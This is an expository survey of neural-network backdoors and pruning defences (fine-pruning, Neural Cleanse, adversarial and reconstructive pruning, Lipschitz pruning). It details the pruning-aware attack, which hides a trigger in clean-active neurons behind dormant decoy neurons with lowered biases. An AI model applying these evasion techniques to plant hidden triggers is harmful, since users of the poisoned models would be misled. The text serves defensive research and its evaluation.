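# Backdoor attacks designed to survive neuron pruning

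## Backdoors and the rules for choosing which neurons to prune

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or property the attacker chose in advance. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor can read ordinary signs as accurately as a clean one but report a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a particular sticker. Neuron pruning is a standard repair. The defender deletes the neurons that appear to carry the response to the trigger, hoping to remove the backdoor with little effect on the network's other behaviour. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing these neurons, and other researchers, or sometimes the same ones, have built attacks that cause those rules to select the wrong neurons.

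### How a network learns a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, explain the idea with a pair of networks that receive the same image. One does the ordinary classification. The other only checks for the trigger, and a last layer lets its result override the classifier's. An attacker can seldom deliver such a pair, because the customer usually specifies the architecture, so the trigger detector has to fit inside the same network as the honest classifier. Gu and colleagues fit it there by poisoning the training set: they add images that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, and train on clean and poisoned images together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, write the objective as

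$$\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_b}\;\ell\big(f(x;w,b),\,y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network with weights $w$ and biases $b$, $\ell$ is the classification error on one example, $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_b$ is the poisoned data. Any ordinary classifier is trained on the same objective, but with different data. Training reduces the error on both kinds of example at once, and an easy way to reduce it on the poisoned ones is to respond to the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture. Xu and colleagues therefore describe backdoor neurons as a shortcut from the triggered input to the attacker's label. The network's ability to learn both tasks suggests that it had spare capacity, and the defence in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is based on this inference.

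Each layer of such a network takes the outputs of the layer before it, forms weighted sums, adds a bias to each and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i=\phi(w_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

The entries of $a_i$ are the activations of the neurons in layer $i$. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. Over a whole test set, "dormant" also covers neurons whose average output is close to zero. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each filter passes over the whole image and produces a map of activations called its output channel. In the pruning papers, each channel counts as one neuron. A defender prunes it by removing the channel or setting its weights to zero.

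A neuron can be dormant on every clean image but respond strongly when the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues observed such neurons in their traffic-sign network, and Liu and colleagues also found them in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser.

### What the attacker controls

A poisoning-only attacker can alter some of the training data but does not control the architecture, the training process or the weights. A supply-chain attacker controls the training or the weights and supplies the finished model, either as a contractor hired to train it or by uploading it for the user to download. Gu and colleagues studied both routes. In their download scenario, the user retrains the model for a new task, and the backdoor can survive the retraining. They planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs and retrained the classifier on Swedish signs. Its accuracy still fell by an average of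 25% when the trigger was present.

The distinction matters for pruning because an attacker who only supplies data cannot directly choose which neurons learn the trigger. A supply-chain attacker can influence which neurons respond to it by adding a penalty to the training loss, changing the network between rounds of training, or writing weights by hand. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks which manipulate the training procedure or the weights are generally harder to remove than attacks which only poison the data.

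The defender has the finished model, can inspect and change all its weights, and usually has a small set of clean examples. The defender does not have the trigger or the poisoned data, and may not know whether the model contains a backdoor.

A good repair brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's intended output. Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

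Papers compute ASR in slightly different ways. Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, leave out test images that belong to the target class. Otherwise, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on a test set of ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. For attacks meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one, Liu and colleagues define ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it. A model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 17% when the trigger appears then has an ASR of 80%.

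### Four senses of stealth

Attack papers use "stealthy" to mean at least four properties. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) separates three of them. Input-space stealth means that neither a person nor a filter detects anything odd in a triggered image. Feature-space stealth means that the network's internal activations for triggered inputs blend with those for clean inputs. Parameter-space stealth means that the weights show no conspicuous neurons for a defender to find. The fourth property, undiminished accuracy on clean inputs, is the oldest, and nearly every attack needs it because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a user who tests the model on held-out data will reject it if it performs badly.

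An attack can have one of these properties without another. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, is hard for people to notice. Xu and Koffas measured an ASR of 99.37% for it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but each of four pruning defences reduced this to below 5%. They also observe that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in feature space than attacks with a crude visible patch. They conjecture that a trigger which changes few pixels needs a stronger internal response to override the rest of the image. Conversely, the Adap-patch attack blends in at the level of activations, but people can see its patch.

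Pruning rules use only the weights and, in some cases, the activations, so an invisible trigger is no evidence that a backdoor will survive pruning. Xu and Koffas tested twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, and each failed against at least one defence that changes the parameters, whether by pruning or retraining.

### The pruning loop

Liu and colleagues set out the basic procedure. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network and gives every neuron a score. The defender then deletes neurons one after another in the order of their scores, measures clean accuracy after each deletion, and stops when accuracy has fallen below a limit fixed beforehand. In their version the score is the neuron's mean activation on clean inputs,

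$$s_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}a_k(x)$$

with $D$ the clean set and $a_k(x)$ the activation of neuron $k$ on input $x$, and the neurons with the lowest scores go first. This is dormancy-based pruning. It needs clean inputs and enough computing power to run the model on them. The labels of those inputs matter only for the accuracy check.

Against an ordinary backdoor, the loop goes through three rough phases. It first deletes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and ASR and accuracy stay the same. It then deletes neurons that respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs, so ASR drops while accuracy holds. Finally, it starts to delete neurons that clean inputs use, accuracy falls, and the procedure ends.

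Liu and colleagues applied the loop to the last convolutional layer of three backdoored networks because they reasoned that later layers encode features sparsely and that pruning there has more effect. ASR collapsed after they had removed between 68% and 82% of that layer's neurons. A real defender has to rely on clean accuracy alone, since measuring ASR requires the trigger. When Liu and colleagues allowed a 4% loss in accuracy, pruning reduced ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. They describe the pruned networks as immune to the attacks, which overstates the result for traffic signs. Still, the large share of neurons they could delete with little loss of accuracy supports the idea of spare capacity. Fine-pruning, the method the paper is named after, adds a brief retraining on clean data after the deletions.

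The order in which neurons are deleted matters so much because pruning stops when it reaches the accuracy limit. If a backdoor neuron comes late in the order, pruning stops before reaching it. Most later work on pruning is aimed at improving this order.

### Other ways to score a neuron

A direct approach is to compare each neuron's response with and without the trigger. The defender has no trigger, so Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reconstruct one. For each possible target class $y_t$ they search for a small patch that turns clean images into that class:

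$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m|,\qquad A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

The pattern $\Delta$ holds the colours of the patch, and the mask $m$ sets, pixel by pixel, how far the pattern covers the original image ($\odot$ is multiplication entry by entry). The term $\lambda|m|$ penalises large patches. A class that needs an unusually small patch is probably the target of a backdoor, because the trigger has already created a short route to it. Wang and colleagues then rank neurons by the gap in activation between clean images and the same images with the reconstructed patch, which one can write as

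$$s_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(a_k\big(A(x,m,\Delta)\big)-a_k(x)\Big)$$

and delete from the largest gap downwards. They stop when the reconstructed trigger no longer works, so this version of the loop has no accuracy limit. It requires a set of clean images for the search and a separate search for every class.

Their results depended heavily on which layer they pruned. In a classifier of German traffic signs, they had to prune about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to bring ASR near zero, and accuracy fell by 5.06 percentage points. In a face recogniser whose corresponding layer had only 160 neurons, ASR fell to 1.6%, but accuracy dropped from 97.55% to 81.4% because the neurons used for the trigger were heavily mixed with those used for ordinary faces. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked far better, reducing ASR to below 1% across four networks while lowering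 accuracy by less than 0.8%.

The rule also depends on reconstructing the trigger accurately. One attack tunes its trigger to excite particular neurons. In a face-recognition model backdoored this way, removing 30% of neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so a defender who tested only the reconstruction would have badly overestimated the repair.

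Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning perturbs neurons on clean inputs, without reconstructing the trigger. It multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, and searches for the values that most increase the error on clean data, keeping every $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ within a budget of $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. With the same budget, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a benign network and assigned most of the misclassified inputs to the attacker's target class, even though no trigger was present.

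Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron with almost no output on clean images can start to fire after a small change to its parameters. Suppose the weighted sum into a neuron is −1.0 and its bias is 0.8, so the total is −0.2 and ReLU returns zero. A disturbance with a budget of 0.3 can change each value by up to 30%, which is enough to raise the sum to −0.7 and the bias to 1.04. The neuron then outputs 0.34 on a clean image. If the sum and bias are both negative, no relative change smaller than 100% can make the total positive. The explanation therefore fits backdoor neurons near their threshold better than those far below it.

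To turn sensitivity into a pruning rule, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solve

$$\min_{0\le m\le 1}\Big(\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\varepsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the average error on the clean set. The inner maximum looks for the most damaging disturbance of the current network. The outer minimum adjusts the masks so that the network stays accurate when left alone and also holds up under the disturbance, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between these aims. Neurons whose masks end up below a threshold lose their weights, with no retraining afterwards. The method is the main example of sensitivity-based pruning.

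Wu and Wang's method needs only a little labelled clean data because it has just one mask value per neuron. ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, has 4,810 neurons and 11 million parameters. With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, the method lowered attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 96.44 percentage points over six attacks and accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning with the same images lowered ASR by 76.33 points and accuracy by 2.00. Part of Wu and Wang's advantage may come from pruning every layer, since fine-pruning prunes only the last convolutional layer.

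Li and colleagues also start from clean data, and use it to damage the model on purpose. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning treats the backdoor as a second task that the network learned beside its main one. An "unlearning" step raises the error on the clean examples until the network does little better than guessing:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\;\ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

with $\theta$ standing for all the parameters. Because the examples contain no trigger, this mostly wrecks the main task and leaves the backdoor fairly intact. The wrecked network, with parameters $\hat\theta$, tends to assign the attacker's target label to every clean image. A "recovering" step then tries to win the lost accuracy back with a much coarser tool. It may not change individual weights, only one mask value per output channel (Li and colleagues speak of filters):

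$$\min_{0\le m\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\;\ell\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big)$$

Finally, the defender takes the original model and deletes the channels whose masks have fallen close to zero. Recovery must be coarser than unlearning, because if it could alter every weight, it would undo the unlearning without identifying which channels to delete.

Li and colleagues explain the low masks by saying that recovery repurposes backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. The formula allows a simpler explanation. All masks start at one and cannot rise above it, so recovery can reduce the error only by turning channels down. When a network gives nearly every input the target label, the channels worth turning down are likely to be those that push towards that label.

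Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also needs about 500 labelled clean images for CIFAR-10. On one model with a BadNets-style patch trigger, deleting 41 neurons cut ASR from 100% to 0.20%. The method outperformed Wu and Wang's against nine of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and against all five that Li and colleagues ran on a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

The last rule needs no data. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger can flip the output only if some neurons react very strongly to small changes in the input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, regarded as a function of the original image, it obeys

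$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\;\le\;\|w_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

On the right, $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the neuron's weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of an earlier layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any vector. The product needs no factor for ReLU because ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. All neurons in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so they can be compared by their own norms alone. For convolutions, Zheng and colleagues approximate the norm from a reshaped copy of the filter's weights because this is faster than computing the exact value.

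Lipschitz-based pruning deletes each neuron in layer $l$ whose value exceeds

$$\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that layer, and $u$ is the one setting that the defender chooses. The standard deviation divides by the number of neurons $K$, not by $K-1$. There is no queue and no accuracy check. This makes the rule usable by someone who has nothing but the weights, and it also means that nothing halts the deletions if the neurons with large bounds turn out to be useful ones. The bound describes the worst imaginable input change, and a neuron may have a high bound without responding to any trigger.

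### Trigger-activated change

To check that neurons with high bounds really are the ones that answer to the trigger, Zheng and colleagues introduced a measure called trigger-activated change (TAC). If $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the true trigger added, then

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\big\|_2$$

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how far a neuron's output moves, on average across images, when the trigger is added. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few neurons in some layers had extreme TAC values, and most of those also had abnormally high Lipschitz bounds. This is good evidence for pruning neurons with high bounds against BadNets, but the correlation may not hold for an attack designed with the bound in mind.

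TAC would be an excellent pruning score, but defenders cannot compute it because the formula requires the true trigger, which they do not have. Researchers who plant their own backdoors do have the trigger, and Xu and Koffas use TAC to compare where in the network different attacks have their effect. The Neural Cleanse score resembles TAC but uses a reconstructed trigger. The two scores can differ even when the reconstruction is perfect. For example, if the trigger raises a neuron's output by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the neuron's mean difference is zero, but its TAC is 2.

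### Four neurons

A made-up layer of four neurons shows how the rules diverge. Each neuron puts out a single number per image.

| Neuron | Mean activation, clean inputs | Mean activation, triggered inputs | Difference | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

C is the backdoor neuron, A and B handle ordinary inputs, and D does nothing. Dormancy-based pruning deletes C and D first because both have a mean activation of zero. Deleting D is harmless. B is next, with a mean of 1.5, but deleting it damages clean accuracy, so pruning stops there. Ranking by the difference in activation removes only C, provided that the reconstructed trigger activates the same neuron as the real one.

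For the Lipschitz rule, the mean of the four bounds is 7.5 / 4 = 1.875. The squared deviations sum to 13.4675, so the standard deviation is √(13.4675 / 4), or about 1.835. At $u=1$ the cutoff is about 3.71, and only C is above it. TAC, computed on the same activations, is exactly 6.0 for C and 0 for D. For A and B, the table shows only that TAC is at least 0.1, because increases on some images may have cancelled decreases on others in the means.

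These columns are not enough to run Adversarial Neuron Pruning or Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. Both methods score neurons using the error of the whole network when its neurons change together, so a neuron's score depends on its connections as well as its own output.

### The assumption behind the rules

All of these rules succeed in the example, or would be expected to, because C has only one job and no other neuron shares it. Each rule uses a different sign to identify such a neuron: inactivity on clean inputs, a jump when a trigger appears, sensitivity to perturbed parameters, survival of unlearning, or large weights. All of them depend on the assumption that the backdoor sits in a few neurons that a defender can separate from the rest. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues explicitly make a version of this assumption, that a backdoor neuron's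 values have clearly different distributions on clean and poisoned inputs, while the difference for a benign neuron is negligible.

"Separable" means that deleting the neuron barely reduces clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' formal set-up, the clean task and the backdoor may share parameters. But their final step keeps or deletes whole channels, so if a channel serves both, the defender must either keep the backdoor or lose some accuracy. This problem also arose in the face recogniser with 160 neurons in its pruned layer, although the attacker did nothing to cause it.

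The Lipschitz cutoff also requires the backdoor neurons to be few. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the neurons in a layer share one raised value and all the others share a lower one. The raised neurons then lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, however large the gap between the two values. That is about 9.9 standard deviations at $p=1\%$ but exactly 3 at 10%, where a cutoff at three standard deviations would delete nothing because no neuron exceeds it. Values in real layers vary more than this, but any rule that prunes outliers becomes less effective as the outliers become more common.

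A small set of neurons can be enough to make an ordinary backdoor work, but removing that set may not disable it. Wang and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they silenced all but the 1% of neurons with the largest activation gap. In the traffic-sign network, however, they had to delete close to 30% of neurons before the attack stopped working. They attribute this to redundant pathways, which let lower-ranked neurons carry the response after the top ones were removed.

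An attacker who knows the rules can target either condition, or the sign that a given rule uses to select neurons. Liu and colleagues took the first step themselves in 2018 by moving the trigger response into neurons that clean inputs also use. Repairs that retrain the whole network depend less on the assumption that the backdoor has its own neurons, since they can change the weights of a shared neuron without deleting it.

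## The 2018 attack that moves the backdoor into clean-active neurons

Liu and colleagues proposed dormancy-based pruning as a defence and, in the same paper, designed an attack to defeat it. Pruning had sharply reduced ASR in their face, speech and traffic-sign networks and lowered accuracy by about 4%. But this success depended on which neurons happened to learn the trigger during training, and the attacker had mixed poisoned examples into the training data without trying to control that.

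The three networks have different triggers. A particular pair of sunglasses makes the face recogniser identify any wearer as one person of the attacker's choice. A noise pattern makes the spoken-digit recogniser report the next digit up, with nine becoming zero. A Post-it note on a traffic sign makes the detector confuse stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. This last attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong category counts as a success. Its ASR is a relative drop in accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the ASR for faces or speech.

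### Four stages of training

The attack, which Liu and colleagues call pruning-aware, requires the attacker to be in the supply chain. The finished model must match the architecture the customer ordered, including the number of neurons in each layer.

The attacker first trains the network on clean data, then deletes the many neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, just as a defender would. The attacker then retrains the smaller network on the poisoned data. Clean inputs use the remaining neurons, so training has to build the response to the trigger into those same neurons. If the smaller network lacks the capacity for both tasks, clean accuracy or ASR comes out too low. The attacker then restores a neuron and retrains, repeating this until both are satisfactory.

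The model now has the wrong shape, so the attacker restores the deleted neurons with their old weights, but lowers their biases to keep them dormant on clean inputs. For example, if the weighted sum into a restored neuron never exceeds 2 on clean inputs, a bias of −3 keeps the total at −1 or below, and ReLU returns zero.

Liu and colleagues call the restored neurons decoys. A defender who ranks neurons by their mean activation on clean inputs will find the decoys at the bottom and delete them first. Since their output is already zero, deleting them changes neither clean accuracy nor ASR. The next neurons in the ranking are ones that clean inputs need, so accuracy starts to fall and the defender stops. The attack is designed to keep ASR from falling before accuracy does, as it would with an ordinary backdoor.

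Liu and colleagues argue that the decoys would not reveal the attack, because these neurons have the same weights in an honestly trained network and would be dormant there too. This argument does not cover the biases, which the attacker has lowered, and they report no test of whether a defender could notice the change. A later attack called Grond prunes repeatedly during training.

### How one neuron can serve both tasks

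A dormant neuron can signal the trigger by becoming active, but a neuron that is already active on clean inputs has to signal it another way. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger could make the neuron respond more strongly than it does to clean inputs, since ReLU has no upper limit, or could suppress a neuron that is normally active.

The four-neuron example from earlier can illustrate both. Suppose neuron A now outputs 4.0 on clean inputs and 9.0 on triggered ones, B stays at about 1.5 on both, and C and D are decoys that output zero. Suppose also that the network chooses among three classes by comparing their scores, and that A's output $a$ affects the scores as follows.

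| Case | Output of A | Correct class, $0.5a$ | Attacker's class, $a-4$ | Some other class, fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Triggered input | 9.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| A deleted | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 1 |

On a clean input, the correct class scores highest, at 2.0. The trigger raises A's output, and the attacker's class then outscores the correct one, 5.0 to 4.5. Deleting A disables the backdoor, but the network then misclassifies clean inputs. Dormancy-based pruning would reach A last, since A has the highest clean activation of the four.

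The attacker's class wins whenever A's output is above 8, so the network will misclassify any clean image that pushes A above 8. An attacker who encodes the trigger in how strongly a neuron fires therefore needs a gap between the neuron's clean and triggered ranges, or has to combine evidence from several neurons.

In the suppression version of this example, the trigger instead reduces A's output to zero, and the attacker wants the class with the fixed score of 1. The last row of the table then describes both a triggered input and the network after pruning, so deleting A does harm by reproducing the trigger's effect on every clean input.

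The encoding also matters for other pruning rules. A defender with an accurate reconstruction of the trigger could rank neurons by how much the trigger raises their activation. Neuron A would rank first in the strength example, where its activation rises by 5.0, but last in the suppression example, where its activation falls by 4.0. Liu and colleagues tested their attack only against dormancy-based pruning and did not establish which encoding their networks had learned.

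### Pruning against the new attack

In the backdoored face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, a larger share than in the network with the ordinary backdoor. The remaining neurons responded to both kinds of input. For speech and traffic signs, Liu and colleagues report that the attack confined activity to between 3% and 15% of the layer's neurons.

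They then ran the pruning defence on all three networks. In the face recogniser, deleting neurons beyond the decoys at first reduced clean accuracy without changing ASR. ASR eventually fell, but by then clean accuracy was below 23%. A defender who stopped at a 4% loss would have kept a fully working backdoor.

In the speech recogniser, by contrast, accuracy and attack success rate both fell gradually as the defender pruned more neurons. The defender now had to lose 55% of accuracy to get the same protection that a 4% loss gave against the ordinary backdoor. A loss that large still makes the defence impractical, but the gradual fall in attack success rate suggests that some neurons mattered more to the backdoor than to the clean task.

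For traffic signs, pruning reduced clean accuracy while ASR stayed high. This result is slightly stronger because, under the untargeted definition of ASR, a fall in clean accuracy alone would lower ASR.

### What the attacker gives up

Before any defence, the pruning-aware attack's ASR was within one percentage point of the ordinary attack's in the face and speech recognisers, but in the traffic-sign detector it was 90%, compared with 99% for the ordinary attack. Liu and colleagues report clean accuracy for traffic signs of 84.9% with the ordinary backdoor and 82.0% with the pruning-aware one, although they write that clean accuracy was the same for both attacks. A customer with a minimum accuracy requirement might reject a model over that 2.9-point difference.

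The attacker must also control the whole training process, because someone who can only poison the training data cannot delete neurons halfway through training or lower biases at the end. The attack takes more work, since the attacker trains the network at least twice, and more times if the pruned version is too small.

Another drawback is that the attack concentrates activity in a few neurons. This protects the backdoor from a defender who only deletes neurons, but it puts the backdoor in the part of the network that further training on clean data can change.

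### Fine-pruning and the gradients of clean-active neurons

Liu and colleagues responded by adding fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data. It starts from the attacker's weights and uses a small learning rate, so it takes much less computation than training from scratch. Their fine-tuning runs took minutes on high-end hardware, whereas by their account, training AlexNet, the network used for speech, from scratch takes more than six days.

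Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Consider a neuron that receives inputs $h$ from the previous layer and has the output $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b)$. On one training example, the gradient of the error $\ell$ with respect to its weights is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\;\mathbf{1}[\,w\cdot h+b>0\,]\;h$$

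The middle factor is 1 when the neuron is active on that example and 0 when it is dormant. If a neuron is dormant on every clean example, its gradient is always zero, so fine-tuning does not change its weights. The weights that carry its output to the next layer do not change either, because their gradients are proportional to that output, which is zero.

This is why Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to miss ordinary backdoor neurons. They expected it to work on the pruning-aware attack because that attack's backdoor neurons are active on clean inputs and so receive updates. Fine-pruning is meant to handle both attacks. Pruning deletes the dormant neurons of an ordinary backdoor, and fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy. If the attack is pruning-aware, pruning removes the decoy neurons and fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor.

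Their results were as follows, with clean accuracy before the slash and ASR after it, both in per cent.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
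| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning worked very well for faces and speech. For traffic signs, it left an ASR of 28.8% against the ordinary attack, meaning the detector classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, up from less than 1% before the repair. Some of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on signs, the accuracy of a detector trained without a backdoor fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, which is an ASR of about 9% by the untargeted definition.

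The gradient explanation fits the traffic-sign results, where fine-tuning alone barely affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the ASR of the pruning-aware one. It fits the other networks less well. In the face recogniser, fine-tuning completely removed the ordinary backdoor, although the explanation predicts that it should have left the backdoor neurons untouched. This could have happened because fine-tuning also changes other neurons, and because a neuron with a mean activation near zero can still be active on a few clean images. A backdoor whose neurons are dormant on average may therefore not survive fine-tuning.

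In the speech recogniser, fine-tuning was less effective against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, leaving an attack success rate of 52.0% instead of 43.5%. With 1,684 test recordings, the sampling error on each figure is only about 1.2 percentage points. Differences between training runs could still account for the gap, since the paper gives a single result for each combination.

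In the speech recogniser, adding pruning to fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 52.0% to 0%, although Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning works equally well against this attack with or without pruning. Adding pruning should make little difference if it removes only decoys from a pruning-aware network. One possible reason for the drop is that pruning went past the decoys and deleted neurons that carried part of the backdoor. This is consistent with the gradual fall in the attack success rate when they pruned the same network without fine-tuning.

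### Choosing between the two attacks

Fine-tuning was supposed to be enough against the pruning-aware attack, so Liu and colleagues had to explain why a defender should also prune. They argue that an attacker who expected only fine-tuning would go back to the ordinary attack, against which fine-tuning is much less effective. To support this, they define the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus ASR and treat the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. They give the values for speech, and the same subtraction gives those for the other networks.

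| Network | Defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Face | Fine-pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Speech | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech | Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

The attacker wants the defender's utility to be as low as possible. The argument holds for traffic signs, where fine-tuning leaves the defender with a utility of −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware attack. It fails for speech, the one case that Liu and colleagues tabulated, where the defender gets 0.555 against the ordinary attack and only 0.468 against the pruning-aware attack. For faces, the two attacks are equally ineffective.

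Their advice to the defender is better supported than their account of the attacker. For speech and traffic signs, fine-pruning has a large advantage against both attacks. For faces, it ties with fine-tuning against the ordinary attack and trails by 0.001 against the pruning-aware one, a difference too small to matter. However, the utility measure is crude because it gives a percentage point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy. An operator for whom one triggered error could be catastrophic would weigh them differently.

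Tests on a wider range of attacks do not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the defender should always use fine-pruning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared fine-pruning with fine-tuning alone on ten attacks on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 5% of the clean training data. Fine-pruning was better on average, with a mean ASR of 21.72% against 38.81% for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did better on three of the ten attacks by the 2018 utility measure. The largest difference was for a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Fine-tuning alone reduced its ASR to 10.76%, while pruning first, as fine-pruning does, left it at 78.72%, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

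### Later tests of the gradient explanation

According to the 2018 account, fine-tuning should remove a backdoor from neurons that clean inputs activate. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, found a counterexample using the same sunglasses trigger. They varied ordinary training choices such as the learning rate, batch size and initial weights, and obtained a face recogniser in which clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons. They did not add decoys or train the network in stages. Fine-pruning lowered the attack success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.71 points.

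*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include all three inventors of fine-pruning, reports a different result for what appears to be the same network. The starting accuracy and ASR are identical, but fine-pruning reduced ASR to 30.12% and lowered accuracy by 6.49 points. The results probably differ because the defender pruned further. If so, fine-pruning could weaken the backdoor, but only with a larger loss of accuracy than the 4% that the 2018 experiments allowed. Veldanda and colleagues also found several networks in which pruning the shared neurons caused large accuracy losses that retraining could not recover. Their own defence omits pruning and retrains the network on images with added noise, at a high learning rate.

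Fine-tuning might fail even on neurons that it can reach, because the gradient also contains the factor $\partial\ell/\partial a$, which measures how much the error would change if the neuron's output changed. When a network already classifies the clean examples correctly and with confidence, this factor is close to zero for all neurons, active or not. The 2018 explanation is mainly about whether a neuron is active and includes little about the size of this factor on clean data.

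Zhu and colleagues measured this in a network with the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a whole image mixed into the picture. Fine-tuning the network for 100 epochs, or passes through the clean data, lowered ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They sorted the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by trigger-activated change and compared the sizes of their gradients. All the gradients were very small, and those of the neurons most affected by the trigger did not differ noticeably from the rest. This shows that an active neuron may get too small an update to matter, but the measurement covers only one batch of 256 images at the start of fine-tuning on one attack, so it does not show that gradients are always this weak.

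Liu and colleagues had foreseen a related weakness. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, so an attacker could look for weights near a local minimum of the clean error, where no small change reduces the error further but the backdoor still works. Fine-tuning would then settle at that minimum and leave the backdoor in place. They suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, and observed that enough noise must erase the backdoor because it amounts to starting from random weights. They did not establish how much noise that would take.

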